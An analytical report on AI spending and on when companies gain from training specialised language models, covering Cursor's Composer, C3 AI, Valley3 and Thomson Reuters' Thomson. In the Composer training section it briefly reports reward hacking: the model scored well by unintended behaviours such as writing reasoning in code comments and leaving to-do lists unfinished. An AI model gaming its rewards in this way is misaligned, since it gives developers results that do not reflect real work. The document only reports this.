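Menlo Ventures is also a major investor in Anthropic, which it discloses. This matters most for its ranking of model developers, which gave Anthropic 40% of companies' spending on language models, ahead of OpenAI and Google. That share of Menlo's $12.5 billion market estimate would be $5 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus later showed 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion from all sources, including $3.8 billion from usage. Menlo therefore overestimated either the market or Anthropic's share of it. The investment gives Menlo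 less reason to exaggerate spending on applications, although Menlo backs application start-ups too.

Models have very probably overtaken applications since then. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $54 billion to $74 billion a year from usage-billed models in the third quarter of 2026. To match those two sellers alone, spending on applications would have had to grow three- or fourfold from Menlo's $19 billion. Cursor's revenue grew that much between November 2025 and May 2026, but Copilot would have needed 45 million to 60 million paid seats to do so.

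The comparison is rough because model developers sell applications too. When a company pays by the token for Claude Code, Anthropic reports the money as usage, although the customer has bought a finished coding tool like Cursor. Counting such tools as applications would raise applications' share of spending, but the extra money would belong to the model developers.

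## When does a specialised model beat a general one?

Cursor turned a negative gross margin into a small positive one partly by moving work to Composer, a model it had specialised for programming. (Cursor has been called Grok Build since November 30, 2026, according to Bonifacic (2026), *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.) The saving depends on Composer doing the work about as well as the models it replaces. Companies have tried for years to beat general models in their own fields, and the best-known early attempt soon lost its lead.

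### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Bloomberg's researchers reasoned that most of the company's uses for a language model were financial and that a specialised model would serve them better (Wu, İrsoy et al., 2023, *BloombergGPT*). They collected 363 billion tokens of financial text from 2007 to 2022, added 345 billion tokens of general text so that the model would also cope with ordinary language, and trained it from scratch on 569 billion of those tokens. *FinGPT* (2023), a paper about an open alternative, puts the cost of the training run at $2.67 million.

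BloombergGPT easily beat the older models that Bloomberg compared it with on financial tasks, but OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that Bloomberg published its paper. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared BloombergGPT with GPT-4 that summer. The researchers came from Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan, so neither Bloomberg nor OpenAI ran the test. Bloomberg kept its model private, so the researchers took its scores from Bloomberg's own paper. The last column of the table gives the scores of small models trained for a single task.

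| Task (score out of 100) | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of sentences from financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Tone of news and social media posts about companies | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Sorting commodity headlines, such as "price up" | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Chains of questions about company accounts | 43 | 76 | 61 |
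| Finding how two named parties are related | not tested | 47 | 56 |

GPT-4 won four of the five comparisons with BloombergGPT. It led by more than 30 points on classifying the tone of financial news sentences and on the account questions, which needed arithmetic and several steps of reasoning. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's greater size explains the result. The training text may be another reason. About 82% of Bloomberg's financial tokens came from web pages, and its own journalism and analysis supplied only 5 billion tokens, less than 1% of the whole collection. A developer that trains on a large part of the web will have used much of the same material.

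The small models did better against GPT-4 than BloombergGPT did, and three of them beat GPT-4 by nine points or more. Specialising could therefore still be worthwhile in 2023 if the task was narrow and thousands of labelled examples already existed.

### Instructions and documents

The cheapest way to specialise a model is to write better instructions, which changes the request but not the model. GPT-4 answered 69% of one set of questions about company accounts correctly, and 78% when Li and colleagues told it to reason step by step. Adding twenty worked examples to the request raised its score for finding names from 36 to 57. But the customer pays for the extra tokens on every request, and instructions add only the knowledge someone has written into them.

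Retrieval supplies some of a company's information without changing the model. Software searches the company's documents and adds the passages it finds to the request. This suits facts that change often, such as prices or regulations. It can fail even when the search finds the right page, as happened at C3 AI, an American company that sells a platform for building AI applications.

Programmers on C3 AI's platform use the company's own language for describing data and business rules, and this language hardly appears on the public internet. In *Why C3 AI Fine-Tunes Its Own Models* (2026), Delgoshaie, Vaddi and two other C3 AI staff tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 97 tasks. Each task gave the model an empty function and a description of what it should do, and software ran the completed code to check it.

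| Set-up | Tasks passed | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| General models with one search of the documentation | 11% | 1–2 seconds |
| General models as agents, with tools for consulting the platform | 60–61% | about 2 minutes |
| Narwhal, C3 AI's own model | 74% | under 1 second |

The search found relevant documentation, but the general models could not write working code from it. Agents did far better because they could consult the platform repeatedly, but they were slow. A programmer who made 30 such requests a day would wait an hour for the agents and less than a minute for Narwhal, which has 27 billion parameters and runs on a single chip.

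Narwhal's advantage in speed is more convincing than its lead in accuracy. It passed about 14 more tasks than the agents, a modest margin on a test of 97. C3 AI trained Narwhal on the company's own code and does not say whether it first removed the solutions to the test tasks. However, Narwhal answered without the tools that the agents had, and might have scored higher with them. All these figures come from C3 AI, which has an interest in persuading companies that they need specialised models.

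### Training on examples

Light fine-tuning changes the model itself. The company trains it on examples of good answers, adjusting either all its parameters or, in a popular method called LoRA, a small set of added ones. This is cheap and works well for repetitive jobs like sorting headlines.

A model trained this way can fail badly when the work changes. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the small model scored 83 at finding names after training on documents similar to those in the test, but the same kind of model scored 17 after training on general news. Fine-tuning can also damage skills that the training examples leave out. In *What I learned from companies training their own models*, Lorica (2026) reports that light fine-tuning at the information company Thomson Reuters improved the targeted tasks while other abilities got worse.

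### Rewards in a copy of the product

Training examples contain finished work, but an agent has to learn the steps that lead to it. The *Composer 2 Technical Report*, published by Cursor's research team in March 2026, is the most detailed public account of how a company trains a model to do this inside its own product. The team tested candidate models on coding knowledge and running cost, and chose to start from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token.

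After some continued pre-training, the team gave the model programming tasks to do on isolated computers that reproduced a real Cursor session, including its tools and a copy of Cursor's servers. The model attempted each task several times, the system scored the results, and training adjusted the model's parameters to favour what it had done in the better attempts. This method, reinforcement learning, works only if the company can tell a good result from a bad one.

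The team also wanted short solutions to easy tasks, so it subtracted a penalty for effort:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that the model used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With invented values of k = 1 and q = 0.5, the model loses 2 points for the first three units of effort, 2 more for the next five and 2 more for the seven after that. The penalty for an unnecessary step is therefore large on an easy task and small on a long one. Since every extra step uses tokens, this part of the training also reduces the cost of serving customers.

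Models trained on rewards often learn to score well in ways their developers didn't intend. During training, Composer began writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using the command line for everything instead of its other tools. It also created to-do lists and left them unfinished. The team monitored for these behaviours and added rewards and penalties to correct them.

Some researchers argue that this kind of training makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't teach it new ones. If so, the average attempt should improve while the best of many attempts stays the same. Both improved in Cursor's training run, which counts against the argument in this case.

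C3 AI trained Narwhal on questions it had answered badly, using rewards from another language model that graded its new answers against a written checklist. Its score on questions held back from training rose from 65% to 83%. Its pass rate on the coding test also rose by 6 to 8 points, although the rewards had not covered that kind of task. Delgoshaie and colleagues found it harder to define a correct answer than to choose a training method, because vague criteria produced inconsistent grades.

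Cursor can also learn from its customers. It deploys new versions of Composer, treats real users' reactions as rewards, and releases an improved version several times a day, according to Cursor's *Composer* page. A company without as many users can't copy this part of the method.

### Teaching a model the language of a field

Continued pre-training normally comes before reinforcement learning, although it takes more data and computing than light fine-tuning. To test its value, Cursor trained three copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder, on different amounts of extra code, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting Cursor's own code earned higher rewards afterwards.

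C3 AI repeated the method on successively stronger base models. Its measure of Narwhal's specialist ability rose each time but levelled off near 75%, even when the base model scored about 99% on a general benchmark. Training with rewards then helped with the kinds of question that training on more text had not fixed.

A model can also forget what it already knew. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had this problem while building Valley3, a model for online shopping that handles text, pictures, video and sound. In *Valley3*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe adding a sound-processing component to Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They trained the combined model in four stages on about 12.6 billion tokens, some 2% of what Bloomberg had used. Only the third stage, of about a billion tokens, was mainly about shopping, and a third of its material was general.

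In a side experiment on a smaller version, the researchers changed the data mixture in that third stage. The table gives the scores on questions about pictures from ByteDance's own field, general picture questions, and sound.

| Training data | Shopping pictures | General pictures | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture questions only | 67.2 | 46.7 | 76.8 |
| Picture questions and text | 76.3 | 49.1 | 68.1 |
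| Picture questions, text and sound | 73.6 | 49.3 | 76.2 |

Adding text made the model much better at shopping and noticeably worse at understanding sound. Mixing some sound recordings back in restored nearly all of that ability but lowered the shopping score by a few points. A company therefore has to keep testing a specialised model on everything it is supposed to do, including jobs unrelated to the new material.

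Training from scratch avoids this problem because there is no earlier ability to lose, but the company has to pay to teach the model everything, including ordinary language. The model also goes out of date quickly. *FinGPT* criticises BloombergGPT for this, since financial markets change constantly and each update would need another expensive training run. Retrieval can give an old model new facts, but it doesn't improve the model's reasoning.

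### How well the specialised models score

Cursor tests Composer on CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' work. One task consisted of logs and a short complaint that a program had reported failure even though its second and third attempts had succeeded. The cause was a fault in a separate tool that the program's developers relied on. In March, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the model it was built from. It beat Opus 4.6, which scored 58.2%, but not GPT-5.4, which scored 63.9%.

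On public tests, the training made less difference. When Cursor ran both models in its own software, Composer 2 beat Kimi K2.5 by 14 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, and by 9 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing. Moonshot reports a much higher SWE-bench Multilingual score for Kimi K2.5, which would cut that gap to less than a point.

Valley3 followed the same pattern. The next table compares its larger version, answering without extended reasoning, on ByteDance's own shopping tests.

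| Task | Qwen3-VL (the base) | Valley3 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising and classifying products | 69.7 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| Returns and complaints | 77.3 | 78.4 | 81.6 | 78.1 |
| Search and recommendation | 76.3 | 76.9 | 74.3 | 74.0 |
| Livestreamed sales | 76.2 | 84.5 | 78.9 | 83.3 |
| Short videos | 82.7 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| Enforcing the platform's rules | 73.6 | 82.7 | 80.0 | 77.4 |
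| Average | 76.0 | 80.5 | 79.3 | 78.9 |

Valley3 leads on four of the six tasks, usually by one to three points. That is a good result for a model with 32 billion parameters, but the general models it narrowly beat were no longer the newest when the paper came out in May 2026. Valley3 improved on its own base model by an average of 4.5 points on these six tasks, but by only about 1.2 points on three public shopping tests.

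Companies have a fair explanation for why their models gain more on their own tests. Public programming tests usually ask for a change of 7 to 10 lines and describe the problem at length, while the typical CursorBench task needs 181 changed lines and comes with a much shorter description. General models may also have memorised the answers to public tests. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one popular programming test after finding evidence of this.

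A company may also score well on its own test because it keeps adjusting its model until the score goes up. Private tests can also leak into training data. In its March report, Cursor wrote that its tasks completely avoided contamination, but in July it left CursorBench out of the results for its next model, Grok 4.5, because an earlier copy of Cursor's own code had accidentally got into the training data. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses this in a footnote and describes the size of the effect as unclear.

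Both explanations are probably partly true, so a gain that also appears on somebody else's test deserves more weight. Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, has some outside support. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it third on an index of coding agents, and it cost between a tenth and a sixtieth as much as the models above it on their expensive settings. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports average costs of $0.44 a task for Composer 2.5's fast version and $4.14 for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on its highest setting. ByteDance has published Valley3's weights, so outsiders can repeat the public tests, though not the ones in the table.

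The evidence from Cisco and Reddit is much thinner, and Lorica's account gives no scores for either. Cisco, which makes network equipment, continued the pre-training of a small open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on billions of tokens of cybersecurity text, and is adding the result to its security products. Reddit adapted one of Amazon's Nova models to moderate discussions, using Nova Forge, a service that supplies partly trained models and the tools to continue training them. Reddit reports that it now misses fewer threats and uses one model for work it used to divide among several. Neither case shows whether a current general model would do the job better.

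### Does the next general model erase the lead?

Sceptics often cite BloombergGPT to argue that specialising is a waste of money, because general developers spend far more on each new model and any lead disappears within months. CursorBench allows a better test of that argument because it includes a specialised model, the open-weight base it came from and several later general models. The results below come from Cursor's July 2026 version, where scores are lower because the tasks are harder than the March version's.

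| Model | Score | Average price per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, highest setting | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Claude Fable 5, low setting | 64.2% | $5.70 |
| Composer 2.5 | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 52.7% | $1.92 |
| Composer 2 | 52.2% | $0.56 |
| Kimi K2.5, the base of both Composers | 31.9% | $0.87 |

The sceptics are right about the quality of Composer 2. By July, Moonshot's newer Kimi K2.7 Code matched it without any help from Cursor, although the name suggests that Moonshot had specialised that model for programming too. In March, Composer 2 was within three points of the best general model that Cursor tested, but by July it was about 20 points behind Fable 5. A company that trained one model and then stopped would have lost its lead, as Bloomberg did.

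But Cursor kept training, and Composer 2.5 scored 11 points higher than Composer 2 on the same Kimi K2.5 base. Of all the computing used to train Composer 2.5, including Moonshot's training of the base model, Cursor did 85%. Most of the improvement must have come from better rewards and more practice, since the base model was the same. C3 AI has also moved its method to stronger open-weight models through five generations, and Narwhal improved each time with the same recipe for continued pre-training. A company can reuse its documents, tests and rewards even after the model it trained with them becomes obsolete.

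C3 AI's evidence shows how much Narwhal improved, but not how its lead over general models changed, because the company gives their scores only for April 2026. General models improved over the same period, so Narwhal's lead could have shrunk even as its score rose.

The method also depends on other companies continuing to give away good models. If Moonshot or Alibaba stopped releasing their best models, specialists would have to start from older ones or pay for a base model of their own.

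Before SpaceX bought Cursor, Cursor announced that the two companies were training a much larger model from scratch with ten times the computing power. Grok 4.5, which they released in July, was trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, but Cursor deliberately used a broader mix than it had for Composer, including science, research papers and office work. This suggests that even a successful specialist expected to gain from more general training. Cursor still sells Composer 2.5 as a lighter, cheaper model and says it will release more models of that size.

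Price is the advantage that specialised models still have over general ones. Composer 2.5 does about as well as Fable 5 on its low setting for a tenth of the price. But much of that difference comes from Anthropic's profit margin, which Cursor avoids by running its own model, rather than from a saving in computing. If Anthropic's 85% gross margin applied to Fable 5, the $5.70 task would cost Anthropic about $0.86 to serve, and roughly $4.84 of the $5.15 price gap would be margin. A general developer could therefore remove most of the price advantage by cutting its own prices, without improving its model.

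### Where specialising has helped

Specialised models have made their clearest gains where a general model could not have learned the material in advance. C3 AI's programming language is an extreme case. ByteDance's results fit this pattern, since two of Valley3's three big gains over its base model were in classifying products and enforcing the platform's rules, and a shopping platform sets its own categories and rules. Bloomberg had less material of its own to teach a model, because much financial text is public.

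A specialised model also has a better chance when the company can check its work. Code either passes its tests or doesn't, which helps explain why the strongest results come from programming. C3 AI had to write a detailed checklist before training with rewards improved Narwhal's answers to open-ended questions. A business whose experts disagree about what makes a good answer will struggle to train a model to produce one.

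Speed and volume can justify a specialised model even if it is no more accurate than a general one. C3 AI's programmers get suggestions in under a second, and the same model now also answers customers' support questions, searches the documentation and supplies tools to other companies' agents, which spreads the training cost over more uses. A company can adopt a specialised model without giving up general ones. Cursor offers Composer alongside models from outside suppliers, so customers can still pay for Fable 5 when a task is hard enough.

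Plenty of routine work needs neither a frontier model nor a specialised one. In *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, says it is wasteful for businesses to use the most expensive models for everything. Dheeraj Pandey, chief executive of the business-software company DevRev, reported that open-weight and frontier models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary company tasks. DevRev designed that benchmark itself, so its result needs the same caution as Cursor's. If the result holds, many companies would gain more from switching to an unmodified open-weight model than from training their own.

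## What does an in-house model cost, and when does it pay?

Switching to an unmodified open-weight model costs a company little beyond the work of choosing and testing it. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw and the Reuters news agency, went much further, adapting Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5 for legal, tax and news work. It launched the resulting model, Thomson, in August 2026 and has published an unusually full account of the cost.

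### Where the $40 million went

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), the technical report from Thomson Reuters, puts the computing cost of the final three-week training run at under $450,000 and the cost of the whole project at about $40 million. The run took 87,842 hours of chip time on Nvidia's B200 processors, so each chip cost at most $5.12 an hour. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, gave reporters the same two figures and said that the $40 million covered two years (LawNext, *Thomson Reuters Launches Thomson, Its Own Proprietary LLM*, 2026). The company's announcement (Thomson Reuters, 2026) confirms that the $40 million includes staff and computing. That sum probably excludes the price of Safe Sign Technologies, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought in 2024 and whose researchers formed the core of the team.

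The final run was therefore about 1% of the bill. Most of the rest paid for research, engineering and experiments. At most three dozen engineers and scientists built the model, and Lorica puts the number at roughly 30. They used up to 368 chips at once, and renting that many for a full year at the same hourly rate would cost about $16.5 million. The team estimates that keeping copies of its data next to the chips avoided more than $1.4 million in transfer fees between February and August 2026, three times the cost of the final run.

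Lawyers and tax specialists also did a lot of the work. Thomson Reuters employs more than 3,000 of them and says that hundreds took part. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) describes partner-level lawyers who worked full-time for months on checklists for the hardest research questions. Others spent thousands of hours choosing between the model's answers. Experts wrote more than 11,000 test items. The team also cut about 19 trillion tokens of candidate text down to the 200 billion it used for continued pre-training.

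Kardos-Nyheim concludes that computing isn't the main constraint, and that a company needs a deep archive and people who know what a correct answer looks like. The cost of the final run supports this, although the experiments must have used far more computing. A company without Westlaw's archive or a staff of legal editors would have to acquire both, so a competitor in law may have to spend more than $40 million. A narrower model can cost much less, since C3 AI says a small data-science group developed Narwhal. For Thomson Reuters, $40 million was a modest sum, about 2% of its revenue of $1.83 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (trend, *Thomson Reuters steigert Umsatz und hebt Jahresziele an*, 2026).

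### What the training added

The technical report compares Thomson with its Qwen base and with other companies' models, using the same prompts and tools for each. The table includes GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which Thomson Reuters tested without adapting.

| Test (score out of 100) | Qwen3.5, the base | Thomson | GLM-5.2, unmodified | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
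| Legal work, average | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.3 |
| Long legal research reports | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| Tax work, average | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| Programming | 43.9 | 39.9 | 56.0 | 57.4 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 | 91.0 | 82.8 |
| Average of all tests | 73.0 | 78.5 | 77.2 | 79.5 |

Thomson is clearly better than Qwen3.5 at the work it was meant for, and it matches a leading closed model on law. But GLM-5.2, which Thomson Reuters could have downloaded, does almost as well on law and tax. Specialised training raised Thomson's score on legal work by about five points, roughly what the company would have gained by waiting for a better open-weight model and using it unmodified.

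That comparison is slightly unfair to Thomson Reuters. GLM-5.2 came out in June, when the team was already working on Qwen3.5, and the company can apply its method to a newer base. According to Hron, the company has changed the base close to half a dozen times in two years. Each version therefore lasts only about four months before a better base appears, so the company has to earn back its training costs quickly or keep reusing the tests, data and software that took most of the $40 million.

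### How many tokens pay for the model?

Thomson's first use is in Tabular Analysis, a feature of CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI assistant for lawyers. The feature can run up to 100 questions on each of up to 10,000 documents, for example when a buyer's lawyers check a company's contracts before a takeover. Hron told Lorica that Thomson handles 5 to 10% of CoCounsel's inference. The rest goes to other models, mostly Claude, according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*.

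If an in-house model only replaces a rented one, the calculation is short:

tokens needed to break even = fixed cost ÷ saving per token

Suppose the rented model costs $5 per million tokens, the list price for text that Claude Opus 5 reads for the first time, and the in-house model costs $1 per million to run. The company then saves $4 per million tokens, so it recovers the $450,000 cost of the run after about 113 billion tokens and the whole $40 million after 10 trillion.

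A saving of $4 is a high estimate, because developers charge much less to re-read stored text and customers can choose cheaper models. The next table repeats the calculation with prices from the earlier sections, using the average price of open-weight models as a rough guide to the cost of running one.

| Comparison | Saving per million tokens | Tokens to recover $450,000 | Tokens to recover $40 million |
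|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 reading new text, against $1 in-house | $4.00 | 113 billion | 10 trillion |
| Opus 5 on the 50-step agent job, against the average open-weight price | $0.78 | 577 billion | 51 trillion |
| Average closed model on OpenRouter, November 2026, against the average open-weight price | $0.42 | 1.1 trillion | 95 trillion |
| The same open-weight model rented from a host | about zero | never | never |

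Thomson Reuters has not published CoCounsel's token count. If Thomson's share of inference stayed at 5 to 10%, CoCounsel would have to process a total of 100 to 200 trillion tokens before Thomson had handled 10 trillion.

The largest possible Tabular Analysis job would cost about $8,000 with Opus 5, assuming that each of the 10,000 documents has 10,000 tokens, that the model re-reads the document for each question at a tenth of the normal price, and that each answer takes 100 tokens. Even if Thomson cost nothing to run, Thomson Reuters would need 5,000 such jobs to save $40 million. That is possible for a product with more than a million users, but most jobs must be far smaller.

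If the company keeps spending $20 million a year on better versions, it needs 5 trillion tokens every year to break even, even at the generous saving of $4 per million tokens. Falling prices for rented models would raise that number. But lawyers' use is growing. Hron told Artificial Lawyer, in *Thomson Reuters CTO Joel Hron on the DeepJudge Deal* (2026), that agents doing longer tasks are driving up token consumption across the industry. He also expects Thomson to take a growing share of CoCounsel's work.

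An in-house model can also pay for itself by raising or protecting revenue, even if it saves nothing on tokens. For a million users, $20 million a year is $20 each. The company would cover that if a better CoCounsel let it charge $2 more a month per user, or kept a few large firms from cancelling. In a blind comparison of more than 3,000 conversations, experts preferred the Thomson system to five OpenAI and Anthropic systems, by a clear margin on legal questions. But Thomson had access to licensed legal databases and Reuters news, while the others had the open web, so customers might have liked a rented model with the same sources nearly as much.

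### What idle chips do to the saving

A company that rents a model pays only for the tokens it uses, but a company that reserves its own chips pays for them even when they are idle. Each running copy of the full-sized Thomson needs eight chips. At $5.12 an hour for each chip, one copy costs about $41 an hour, or $360,000 a year.

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the chips ÷ (millions of tokens an hour at full load × share of capacity used)

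The table assumes that one copy can process 100 million tokens an hour at full load and that the rented model again costs $5 per million tokens. The capacity figure is invented, but idle time would have the same effect with another figure.

| Share of capacity used | In-house cost per million tokens | Saving per million tokens | Tokens to recover $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.41 | $4.59 | 8.7 trillion |
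| 40% | $1.02 | $3.98 | 10 trillion |
| 10% | $4.10 | $0.90 | 44 trillion |
| 5% | $8.20 | −$3.20 | never |

One copy of the model running at 40% of capacity saves about $1.4 million a year. Thomson Reuters would need about 14 copies running at that level to cover $20 million a year.

Keeping chips in use 40% of the time is hard for a product that lawyers use at work. A week has 168 hours and an office week about 45, so chips that work only in office hours are idle nearly three-quarters of the time. Thomson Reuters reduces this idle time by sending less urgent American requests to chips in other regions. It has also cut the start-up time of most of its models to about five minutes. Large models often take 20 minutes or more to start, so companies have to keep spare copies running in case demand jumps. Companies with one office and no night-time work have fewer ways to keep their chips busy.

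### Renting and managed customisation

The simplest way to avoid idle chips is to use a hosting company's chips instead of buying your own. According to Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, dozens of companies host open-weight models. A host can fill its chips with many customers' work, but a single company rarely has enough work to fill its own. At the average OpenRouter prices, a company that processes a trillion tokens a year would pay about $470,000 for closed models and $50,000 for open-weight ones, so it could save about $420,000 a year without training a model.

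Managed customisation, the route Reddit took with Nova Forge, lies between renting and building a model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, introduced Nova Forge in December 2025. According to the AWS documentation, customers can mix their own data with material selected by Amazon and set their own rewards for reinforcement learning. The service costs $100,000 a year, and help from Amazon's engineers costs extra, according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio.

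The fee pays for itself at 25 billion tokens a year if the customer saves $4 per million tokens, and at about 240 billion if the saving is $0.42. Both volumes are a tiny fraction of what Thomson needs, but the fee is only part of the cost. The customer also needs staff to prepare the data, write the tests and judge the answers, the kind of work that made Thomson expensive.

| Route | Fixed cost | Who pays for idle chips | Can the customer take the model elsewhere? |
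|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model billed by usage | almost none | the developer | no |
| Unmodified open-weight model from a host | choosing and testing | the host | yes |
| Nova Forge | $100,000 a year, plus staff | probably the customer | AWS documents no way to do so |
| Thomson | about $40 million over two years | Thomson Reuters | yes |

Reddit's moderation model is the best-known result from Nova Forge. Amazon's Rohit Prasad told CNBC that Reddit's engineers had found the model better than the large commercial ones. Prasad was selling the service, and his comparison dates from 2025. Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) names Booking.com, Sony and Nomura Research Institute among the other early customers.

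A Nova Forge model runs on a private connection inside Amazon's cloud, and Info-Tech Research Group points out that AWS describes no way to export the model's parameters. A customer that stops paying Amazon could keep its data and tests but would probably have to train another model. In August 2026 River AI raised $1.1 billion from investors to help companies train models that they keep.

Cutting the token bill is a poor reason for most companies to train a model, because renting an open-weight one saves nearly as much. Training has to justify its cost through better results or some other benefit that doesn't show up in the bill.

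### Control, privacy and speed

In *Why we built Thomson*, Thomson Reuters says it wanted control over how the model performs, what it costs, where it runs and how it protects clients' data. Hron compared a rented model to a rented house, which provides a roof but builds no equity. The comparison overstates the value of owning a model, because a house keeps its value much longer than four months. The tests and prepared data are closer to equity, and a company can build them while renting a model.

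The gain from controlling the model's behaviour was clearer. Qwen3.5 scored 51.5 on the company's test of political neutrality, a serious fault in a product from the owner of a news agency. Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London first retrained the model's values, which raised the score to 85.3 and took 210 hours of chip time, or about $1,100 at the same rate. Thomson's later training raised it to 97.3. Only the developer of a closed model could have retrained it in this way, although GLM-5.2 scored 91.0 without Thomson's training.

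Privacy matters to law firms, which owe their clients confidentiality and may have to keep documents in a particular country. Thomson Reuters can stop requests from leaving a region, even if someone configures the system wrongly. But a rented model need not expose much either, because corporate agreements usually bar developers from training on customers' data, according to Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture*. While Thomson handles only 5 to 10% of the work, most of CoCounsel's text still passes through models that other companies control.

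Speed can justify a small specialised model, as it did at C3 AI. It is a weaker argument for a model of Thomson's size, which is slow to load and needs eight chips. The company gains control over capacity because it can send work to another region when one is full, instead of waiting for a supplier to raise its limits.

### When the supplier sells to your customers

The economist Christian Catalini puts independence first among the reasons, in an essay that 홍 (2026) presents in *AI시장, 세 갈래로 쪼개지고 있다*. Catalini argues that companies adopt open-weight models for their price but keep using them for the control they give. He compares AI developers with Amazon in 2017, when Walmart told some of its technology suppliers not to run their work for it on Amazon's cloud. Walmart had no complaint about the service but did not want to strengthen a company that was trying to take over retail. Netflix stayed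 on the same cloud because it competes with only one part of Amazon.

Catalini adds that model developers used to sell a general ingredient but now sell finished products for law, finance, medicine and office work. A customer that customises a rented model builds its own know-how into a supplier's system. Even if the supplier promises not to keep the customer's data, it can still raise its price, withdraw the model, tighten its rules or launch a rival product. Catalini expects the most valuable part of the market to be specialised systems that customers control.

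Legal software fits his argument well. By June, a few months after Anthropic released its legal tools, Lambert and Gebauer (2026) were asking in *Legal AI, Trust, and Agents* whether a model developer was itself becoming a legal workplace. The day before Thomson appeared, Harvey launched Tenet, its first model of its own, which it had adapted from Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot.

Yet Thomson Reuters still buys from a rival. CoCounsel relies mostly on Claude, and the company expanded its partnership with Anthropic in May, after Anthropic had entered its market. Its in-house model, Thomson, gives it a credible alternative for some of the work and perhaps a better bargaining position. Hron says the model will not end the company's work with outside developers.

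Nova Forge is a stronger counterexample. Its customers want models trained on their own data, which makes them the group that Catalini expects to insist on control, but they accept a model that they may not be able to move elsewhere. Sony does so even though its film studio competes with Amazon's. AT&T plans to use more open-weight models, but its aim is to keep its bills flat. Catalini is probably right about companies whose supplier threatens their main business, as Amazon threatened Walmart. For the others, convenience and price seem to matter more than control.

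Open-weight models don't bring complete independence either. Alibaba increasingly keeps its best models behind its own API, and Moonshot and Mistral have added restrictions to their licences, according to daily.dev's summary of Alderson's post. In July 2026 Alibaba said it wanted to charge its largest users. A company can keep using a model it has already downloaded under the original licence, so such changes affect only later versions. Chinese models also carry a political risk in the United States, where Senator Tom Cotton has warned of hidden backdoors.

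Hron says that Thomson isn't tied to Qwen, and the company's repeated changes of base model support his claim. Thomson Reuters could therefore survive the loss of any one supplier of open-weight models, and law firms have begun to ask whether they can have the same independence. Thomson Reuters is in early talks about licensing Thomson directly to large firms and corporations, some of which want to train it further on their own documents. If those deals go ahead, the company will recover part of the $40 million from customers who would rather rent a model from it than from Anthropic.

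## How much of the value stays with the users?

Thomson Reuters may recover part of its $40 million by licensing its model, but most companies that use AI have nothing extra to sell. They gain through lower costs or better work, which don't count as anyone's AI revenue, and some of the benefit passes to staff or customers. People who use a free chatbot at home also gain.

### Where the 2% figure comes from

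In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value their innovations create. Customers get nearly all the rest, mostly through lower prices.

Nordhaus reasoned that an innovation lowers the cost of making something. The producer can keep the saving by leaving its price alone, or give it away by cutting the price. To find out which happened, he studied productivity, prices and profits in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that producers kept about 7% of a saving at first, and that competition then eroded this extra profit by about 20% a year, while the lower cost lasted. A simplified version of the calculation is

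share kept = initial share × d ÷ (d + e)

where e is the yearly rate at which the profit erodes and d is the rate at which future gains are discounted, less the growth of output. With d at 9%, the formula reproduces his result: 7% × 9 ÷ 29 = 2.2%. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the estimate to major industries and still found that producers captured only a tiny fraction.

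His average covers a whole economy, while only a handful of developers sell the leading language models, which should raise the initial share. But imitation is faster than usual, and the price of mid-range models has been halving about every 19 months, equivalent to an erosion rate of 44% a year. The table shows the effect of both changes, using an invented initial share of 30% for a market with few suppliers.

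| Case | Initial share | Erosion per year | Share kept in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's average | 7% | 20% | 2.2% |
| Few suppliers | 30% | 20% | 9.3% |
| Few suppliers, profits eroding as fast as token prices | 30% | 44% | 5.1% |
| Many suppliers, profits eroding as fast as token prices | 7% | 44% | 1.2% |

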